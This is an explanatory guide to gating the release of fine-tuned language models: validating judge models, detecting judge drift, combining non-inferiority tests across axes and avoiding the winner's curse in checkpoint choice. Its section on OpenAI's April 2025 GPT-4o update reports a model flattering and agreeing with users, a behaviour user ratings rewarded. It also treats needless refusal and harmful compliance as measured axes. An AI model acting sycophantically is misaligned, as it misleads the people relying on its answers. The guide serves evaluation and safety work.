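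Neither the Network's advice on judges nor its general advice on sample size gives a minimum number of labels or a required level of agreement. The guidance is mostly about capability and leaves out much of what a release gate covers, including automated refusal testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. A team could follow all of it when testing arithmetic and still have no official standard for deciding whether a judge can detect sycophancy or harmful compliance. According to Arawjo, the Canadian AI Safety Institute goes a little further in its proposed guidance by asking evaluators to mitigate judges' errors.

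The NIST draft also focuses on capability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to add reliability, including whether a system behaves consistently when it repeats a task. It also warned about mistakes in answer keys. In a test of customer-service agents, some agents that confidently solved a task were marked wrong, which made them look overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, the agents' ability to predict their own success looked better in almost every case. The human labels used to validate a judge can contain similar mistakes, so it is worth having a second person check a sample of them, particularly those the judge disagrees with.

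### When the judge changes

Judge drift is a change in how a judge scores the same answers. It can happen when a provider replaces the judge model, somebody edits the judge's prompt, or a service changes how it runs the model. If a team scored the base model in March and the fine-tuned model in June, judge drift can look like a gain or loss from fine-tuning.

Sunkavalli studied five version changes in judge models. Each shifted the average score by more than chance could explain, in some cases making the judge harsher and in others more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower, out of 1,000, than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points higher than the original Nova Lite. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to the study partway through, so a team that fixes its judge's version may still lose access to it.

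Drift is worse when a judge's scores stop separating good work from bad than when their average changes. Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones, but its final scores no longer did. A team that checked only the explanations would have missed the failure. With such a judge, almost any two versions of the support assistant would look equally good.

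A better judge can still make old and new scores incomparable. On test proposals with known flaws, Gemma 4 separated good from bad much better than Gemma 3. But it also gave weak proposals lower scores than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher scores, so adding a fixed number of points couldn't make the two sets of scores match.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version on a small set of anchors, which are fixed items that both versions score. The check takes about 200 calls to the judge:

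1. Are more than half of the scores the same, or does the judge barely separate good items from bad ones? If so, don't use it.
2. Has the order of the items changed more than it does when one version scores them twice? If so, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. Do more than 10% of items fall on the other side of the pass mark? If so, adjust the scores using the anchors.

They set these limits after seeing most of their results, so the limits need more testing. In one later test, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 moved 12.5% of the anchors across the boundary but 33% of a larger set. Adjusting the scores reduced the 33% to 19%, still too high for a gate with a margin of two or three points.

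A release team that keeps both models' answers can have the new judge rescore all of them, which is easier than converting old scores. The first check is still useful, because rescoring doesn't help if the new judge gives every answer a 3.

Changing a judge's prompt also requires validating the judge again. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that small edits to a judge's prompt can change an evaluation's conclusions. When Zhang and Yang reworded their prompt without changing its meaning, Mistral Small 3.2 recovered part of its score range, while the older version's scores were unaffected. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions, the judges' order from harshest to most lenient stayed almost the same in Portuguese, but not in English.

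Human labels describe the answers, so many of them remain valid when the judge changes:

| What changes | What the team can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version or settings | Answers and human labels | Judge scores for both models, error rates and the correction |
| Wording of the judge's prompt | Answers, and labels the team didn't use to write the new wording | The same |
| Meaning of the rubric | Answers | Human labels and everything after them |
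| Fine-tuned model | The base model's answers and labels | Labels and judge scores for the new model's answers, error rates and the correction |

When the fine-tuned model changes, the new batch for labelling should again include some of the base model's answers. Otherwise the labellers will know that every answer comes from the new candidate. Repeating some answers from the last round also shows whether the labellers have become stricter or more lenient since then.

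### What the judge may be used for

A judge model can be useful before it is good enough to support a release decision. The evidence needed to trust its verdicts depends on how they will be used.

| Use | What happens next | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases for review | A person reads each flagged answer | Flagged answers contain more failures than a random sample |
| Raising an alarm | A person investigates | A known false-alarm rate, and a way to detect changes in the judge |
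| Supporting a decision to ship | The scores help decide whether customers get the model | Blind human labels on both models' answers, and a corrected loss within the margin |

Even a mediocre judge can save a lot of time when it is used to sort answers for review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, and a judge passes 90% of the good ones and fails 80% of the bad ones. It flags 135 answers, of which 40 are bad. That is about 30%, compared with 5% in a random sample. But its r² is only about 0.20, so it would only slightly reduce the number of labels needed for a release decision. It also passes ten bad answers, so the reviewer should regularly read some of the answers it passed.

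Alarms are mainly for monitoring a product after release, when scores arrive continuously. Checking after every new score can produce many false alarms, because each check is another chance to be wrong. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried a common method that tests the most recent scores for a significant change at the 5% level. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams where nothing had changed.

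Li's alternative regularly gives the judge a few items from a fixed set with human labels. The product can't affect those items, so any change in their scores must come from the judge. The method treats each new score as a small bet that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the chance that a starting stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. If the product's scores set off an alarm and the fixed items' scores do so first or soon afterwards, the team should suspect the judge.

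When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge without telling the monitor, the monitor identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge was given a stricter prompt instead, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. The team has to test the fixed items often enough, because if they reveal a change in the judge too slowly, the team may wrongly conclude that the product has got worse.

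Smaller shifts take more fixed items to detect. In Sunkavalli's experiment, scoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100. An alarm of either kind is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much worse the product is or whether a candidate is within its margin.

The third use needs the full validation procedure, carried out with the same judge and candidate. Sunkavalli's results show that a judge's individual decisions can remain far from reliable even after adjustment. With a pass mark of 600 points, the harshest of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After adjustment with 100 human-scored essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the 12 judges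 should make pass/fail decisions without human help.

A release gate usually depends on an average over many answers, and a good correction can make that average accurate even when many single verdicts are wrong. But if one confirmed leak of a customer's address is enough to block the release, people have to check every leak the judge flags and a random sample of the answers it passed. If the team can't collect enough labels for a protected axis, the judge's scores can still be used to send the candidate to human review, but they shouldn't be used to approve the release.

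## Combining the axes into a decision to ship

A release gate has to turn many comparisons, which seldom all agree, into one decision. The clearest guarantee comes from shipping a model only if it passes a separate non-inferiority test on every protected axis. This rule needs no correction for running many tests, but it blocks many sound models unless each test has a large sample. A mixed rule is usually more practical. Under it, a regression on some axes can block the release, a regression on others only prompts a closer look, and the axis the team trained for must improve.

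### Three ways to combine the results

A weighted total multiplies the change on each axis by a weight and adds the products. If tone has a weight of 0.2 and safety a weight of 0.4, a ten-point gain in tone offsets a five-point rise in harmful compliance. Few people would accept that trade if a colleague proposed it, but it follows from the weights.

One advantage of this method is that a large gain can outweigh a trivial loss. It also requires the company to decide openly what a point on each axis is worth. The combined score is more precise than the individual scores because independent errors partly cancel. If four axes each have a standard error of 1.0 point, their average has a standard error of 0.5 points.

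Companies that run A/B tests (experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of a product) call such a total an overall evaluation criterion. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, warn that developing a good one takes long research and wide agreement within the company, and that staff can struggle to interpret a complicated total.

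The every-axis rule ships a model only if it passes on each axis separately, so a gain on one axis cannot offset a loss on another. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends assessing each category of risk separately in this way. A case study in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* shows why this can matter. Its gate had five axes: task success, memory of earlier turns, speed, safety, and the share of answers that cite evidence. In 38 test runs, the gate rejected two builds outright, but it would have released both without the evidence axis.

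Under this rule, a model that is much better for nearly every customer can still fail because of one narrow shortfall. The rule also gives the team an incentive to measure less, since each new axis is another way for a model to fail.

Under a mixed rule, the axes affect the release in different ways. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, a team can set each measure to block the release, request a review or only appear in the report. Critical failures on a fixed list, including leaks of personal data, block the release even if the measure is set to report only. Scores from a judge model are normally set to request a review at first, and can block a release only after the judge has passed validation.

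For the support assistant, reasoning and safety would be blocking axes, and answer length would be a warning axis. Support quality would be the target axis. It has to improve because every new version carries some risk of unmeasured damage, and customers have no reason to take that risk for a model that is no better.

The team has to write down what must happen after a warning, for example that a named person reads 50 answers and records a decision. Otherwise people will ignore a warning when they like the model and treat it as a veto when they don't.

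### The chance of shipping a bad model

Running many tests usually produces more false results, so a gate with twelve axes might seem to need a stricter threshold on each. Under the every-axis rule, it doesn't. Suppose the candidate's true loss on reasoning is beyond the margin. It can't ship without passing the reasoning test, and a 5% non-inferiority test passes such a model at most 5% of the time:

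P(passes all twelve tests) ≤ P(passes the reasoning test) ≤ 0.05

The other eleven tests can only lower this chance. The same argument works whichever axis is bad, and the limit is still 5% if several are bad.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) illustrates it with upholstery fabric that had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. A buyer who tests each property at the 5% level, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test, has at most a 5% chance of accepting fabric that falls short of one or more of the standards.

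Berger's proof doesn't require the test results to be independent. This is useful for a release gate because scores for axes such as refusal and harmful compliance often come from the same answers. The risk of wrongly passing a model is closest to 5% when the model only just fails on one property and is excellent on all the others, which roughly describes a fine-tuned model with a single narrow regression.

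AI researchers already use the method. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) accepts a cheaper way of running an image generator only if it passes on two benchmarks. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combines several checks that share a margin of 0.02, and acknowledges that nobody has validated this margin externally. The 5% guarantee covers only losses beyond the chosen margins, so it can't protect customers if the margins are too wide. The guarantee also fails if the scores come from a biased judge.

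The guarantee applies to each candidate separately. If a team submits 20 bad candidates over a year, and each has the full 5% chance of passing, one will pass on average.

A single target axis needs no correction under the same argument. But if the company would accept an improvement on any one of three target axes, a useless model has three chances to look better. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of such axes, which gives about 1.7% for each of the three.

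### The chance of blocking a sound one

If a sound model has a 90% chance of passing each of twelve independent tests, it passes all of them 28% of the time (0.9¹²). With ten tests at 80% power, a common target, the figure is below 11%.

Schultzberg and colleagues address this by dividing the acceptable chance of a wrongful block among the axes. For a sound model to pass at least 80% of the time with twelve axes, each test may wrongly block it at most 20% / 12 = 1.7% of the time, so each test needs 98.3% power. The table shows what this requires. The last column assumes that the two models disagree on 10% of prompts and that the margin is two points.

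| Axes | Sound models that pass if each test has 80% power | If each has 90% power | Power each test needs for 80% overall | Prompts per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 80% | 1,550 |
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 95% | 2,710 |
| 8 | 17% | 43% | 97.5% | 3,250 |
| 12 | 7% | 28% | 98.3% | 3,560 |

With twelve axes, each test needs about 2.3 times as many prompts as a single test would. This is a large increase, but much smaller than a team might expect from the 7% in the table.

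These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because related axes tend to pass or fail together. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a sound version taking five tests, each with about 80% power. It passed all five 33% of the time when the measures were independent, and 77% of the time when they were almost perfectly correlated. A team can also merge axes that measure the same thing. During its pilot runs, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* merged task success and helpfulness because the two scores ranked every run in the same order.

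If any significant drop blocks release, a gate with twelve independent axes and a 5% threshold will block an unchanged model 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% of the time. Larger tests don't help, because the false-alarm rate stays at 5% per axis. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real losses harder to detect. Under the every-axis rule, larger tests let more sound models pass while the chance of passing a bad one stays at or below 5%.

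*AGO AI Quality Gate* tested a more permissive rule, which ships a model unless a regression looks likely. In simulations with 200 test cases, the rule's stricter settings shipped 22% of candidates that were five points worse than the base model and 76% of candidates that hadn't changed. A non-inferiority test with the same 3-point margin would ship about 1% of the worse candidates, but only about 22% of the unchanged ones. Two hundred cases are too few for either rule to separate the two groups reliably, so the choice of rule determines whether the team more often ships worse models or rejects unchanged ones.

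AGO's default settings did worse, shipping between 30% and 44% of the worse candidates, depending on the number of cases. A crude rule that compared the two pass rates and allowed a three-point drop shipped between 29% and 42%.

### Guardrail metrics at Spotify

Online experiments face almost the same decision as a release gate. A change that makes people play more music might also make them listen to fewer podcasts, so an experiment on music needs to check both. Spotify calls the second measure a guardrail metric, meaning one that must not get worse by more than a set margin. Under the company's rule, as Schultzberg and colleagues describe it, a change ships only if:

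1. At least one success metric improves significantly.
2. Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
3. No success, guardrail or other monitored metric gets significantly worse.
4. No check on the experiment itself fails, such as whether each version reached the planned share of users.

The third condition tests the guardrail metrics again, this time for any drop. With enough users, a loss can be within the margin and still be statistically significant. Schultzberg and colleagues use this test to catch margins that are wider than necessary, and they make each test strict enough to keep the total number of false alarms low. For a fine-tuned model, a significant drop within the margin makes more sense as a warning than as a veto, because the team has already agreed to accept a loss of that size.

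Schultzberg and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further checks. In the simulation, the new version was better and did not harm the guardrails, so a good decision rule would usually result in shipping it. When all the metrics were independent, the new version shipped 26% of the time without corrections to the design and 86% of the time with their corrections.

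They also report that experimenters hesitate to make some metrics guardrails because the test would need too many users, but still consider those metrics when they decide. The metrics then influence the decision without any control over the errors they cause. A team might be tempted to do the same with safety, calling it a warning axis because its safety test is too small to make it a blocking one.

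### Choosing among checkpoints

A training run usually saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages, and the team has to pick one. If the team runs them all through the gate and submits the one with the best score, the gate's guarantee no longer holds.

Each score is a checkpoint's true performance plus some luck, so the highest score probably belongs to a lucky checkpoint. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If K checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score is too high by an average of:

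inflation = κ_K × SE

SE is the standard error of each score, and κ_K is the average maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four checkpoints and 1.77 for 16. With a standard error of one point, picking the best of 16 checkpoints therefore inflates the winning score by almost two points.

Choosing the best of 16 checkpoints can greatly raise the chance of releasing a model that should fail the gate. Suppose all 16 have a true loss equal to the margin, so each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that the best one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%. Checkpoints from one run have correlated errors, because the team compares them all with the same base model on the same prompts. If half of the error variance is shared, the chance is about 31%, still about six times what the team intended.

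A one-half share is realistic, at least for a related problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small test. Between 44% and 60% of the error variance was specific to each rewrite. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 items, and by one to five points when it had 256. These loops reused the same items for many rounds, so choosing once among a few checkpoints should inflate the score less.

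Public leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Over 14 benchmarks, the top model's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points. They estimated that the top score on the full SWE-bench Verified was inflated by 0.9 points. That top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. In simulations for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), privately testing ten variants on Chatbot Arena raised a company's best score by about 100 points.

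The remedy is to compare the checkpoints on one set of prompts, fix the choice, and then run the gate on only that checkpoint, using prompts that played no part in the choice. *PragReST* (2026), for example, picks a checkpoint using newly generated questions and reports results on four benchmarks that share no items with them. The separate benchmarks are more important here because the selection scores come from the same judge that supplied the training reward. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same separation for automated searches over prompts, with the shortlist fixed before the final scoring begins.

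A held-back set removes the inflation caused by selection but not ordinary sampling error. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items corrected the average bias in a loop's reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about six points. The gate's set therefore has to be as large as it would need to be without selection.

If the chosen checkpoint fails and the team tries the runner-up on the same held-back prompts, the team is now using those prompts for selection. A team that wants a second attempt can plan for it by testing each candidate at the 2.5% level, which keeps the total risk of a false pass to at most 5%.

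Luck in the *base* model's score has the opposite effect. If the company picked its current model because it scored best on some set of prompts, that score is probably too high, which makes it harder for a new model to beat. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use this to save money. A team that reuses the base model's old results has to run only the new model on those prompts, so 256 new evaluations give 256 paired comparisons instead of 128.

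They proved that this doesn't raise the rate of false upgrades above the nominal level if each answer is scored as right or wrong and the team fixed its training plans before seeing the results. Their proof covers a test for improvement, so it applies to the target axis but not to a blocking axis with a margin. It also doesn't hold if the team picks the new model using those same prompts.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

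OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is an example of a failure that none of the release axes measured. According to OpenAI, the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

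The review had four main parts. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Experts talked to the model to see how it felt to use. A small A/B test measured users' ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

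The automated tests and the A/B test looked good, and only some experts' impressions counted against the update, so OpenAI launched it. Sycophancy wasn't on the experts' list of things to check, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the deployment tests.

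By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, something was clearly wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to limit the damage, and on Monday it began the rollback. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

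With a formal gate on the axes it had at the time, OpenAI would still have shipped the update, probably with more confidence. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The A/B test was misleading because sycophancy increased users' approval.

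A gate with a blocking axis for sycophancy would very likely have stopped the launch, since the change was large enough for ordinary users to notice within days. A weighted total might still have let the model through, because good scores for approval and coding could have offset a bad score for sycophancy. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. If so, averaging over all conversations would have hidden the problem even on a sycophancy test, and the gate would have needed to score personal advice separately.

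A gate would also have had to test the final model with all the changes combined and with memory switched on. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so a test without memory could understate the sycophancy.

In a more recent case, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar". A safety concern outweighed the wish to launch, but other teams can't tell from the quoted phrase alone where the bar was or how to set their own.

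### Human overrides and staged release

The experts who had doubts about GPT-4o needed a way to turn their doubts into evidence. A team can let its testers hold a release for a few days while somebody writes prompts to test for the suspected fault and runs both models on them. A hundred conversations in which the user is plainly wrong would probably have revealed a change as large as OpenAI's. Letting testers block a release permanently because of a feeling is harder to justify. Lambert notes that slightly odd models are common and that it can be very hard to pin down what is off, so a team that blocked every such model might never ship.

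People should normally use the override only to stop a model that passed, because releasing one that failed would mean changing the rule after seeing the results. If the margin was wrong, the team can change it for the next candidate. The exception is an emergency, such as a base model that has started giving out customers' addresses. A replacement that fails on tone is better than that, and the team can write down in advance who may approve such a release and which axes they may waive.

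A model that passes the gate can go to a small share of customers first. Suppose the company answers 20,000 billing questions a month. If 5% of them go to the new model for half a month, it answers 500 questions, compared with 10,000 in a full release over the same time. If a kind of failure never appears in those 500, its true rate is probably below 0.6%. A staged release is therefore good at finding common problems that the test prompts missed, but it can't replace a large test for rare ones.

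A live trial that counted only happy customers would repeat the mistake made with GPT-4o. Better measures include how often staff have to correct a refund and how often customers contact the company again about the same problem. The company should keep the old model ready and switch back to it if any measure passes its written limit.

### The support assistant's result

Suppose the company has fixed its rule, chosen a checkpoint on a separate selection set, and validated the judge on both models' answers. The table shows the results in percentage points unless otherwise stated. The figure in brackets is the worst case consistent with the data.

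| Axis | Requirement | Scoring | Corrected result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support quality (target) | Must improve | Judge on 4,000 prompts, people on 400 of them | +6.0 (+3.1) | Pass |
| Reasoning | Fall of less than 2 | Answer key, 2,500 prompts | −0.6 (−1.5) | Pass |
| Accuracy in Polish | Fall of less than 4 | Answer key, 900 prompts | −1.2 (−3.1) | Pass |
| Coherence on safety prompts | Fall of less than 1 | Judge, corrected with human labels | −0.1 (−0.5) | Pass |
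| Harmful compliance | Rise of less than 1 | Judge flags answers, people check them and a sample of the rest | +0.3 (+1.4) | Inconclusive |
| Needless refusal | Rise of less than 3 | Judge, corrected with human labels | +0.8 (+2.6) | Pass |
| Sycophancy | Rise of less than 3 | Judge, corrected with human labels | +0.9 (+2.7) | Pass |
| Giving out an address | Rate below 0.1% | Program and human check, 3,000 attempts | 0 cases (just under 0.1%) | Pass |
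| Answer length | Warning if it changes by over 20% | Word count | +27% | Warning |

The company can't ship this model yet because the test is too small to tell whether harmful compliance rose by more than the one point the company was willing to accept, or whether it rose at all. Under a weighted total, the model would probably have shipped, since even with equal weights the six-point gain in support quality exceeds the combined measured losses of 3.9 points. It would also have shipped under a rule that blocks a release only for significant drops, because none of the losses is significant.

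The company expected that the result on this axis might be close to the limit, so it planned for one extension and therefore tests the axis at the 2.5% level each time. The standard error was 0.56 points, which gives a worst case of 0.3 + 1.96 × 0.56 = 1.4. If the company triples the number of prompts and labels, the standard error falls to about 0.32. If the measured rise stays at 0.3, the worst case is then 0.9, and the model passes.

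In the first round, people labelled both models' answers to 420 prompts, so the extension needs another 840 prompts, or 1,680 answers. At two minutes per answer, that takes 56 hours. Widening the margin to 1.5 points instead would take no time, but the company ruled that out when it wrote the margin down.

One reader is enough to check the length warning. She looks at 50 pairs of answers and finds that most of the extra words are repeated offers of further help, which are tiresome but harmless. The company records this and leaves the fix for the next round of training. It could also add an instruction to keep answers short, but that might change the other results, so the model would have to go through the gate again.

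If the new assistant passes the harmful compliance check after the extension, it goes to 5% of customers. If it fails, the gate blocks it despite its six-point gain, and customers keep the old assistant while the team works on a safer candidate.
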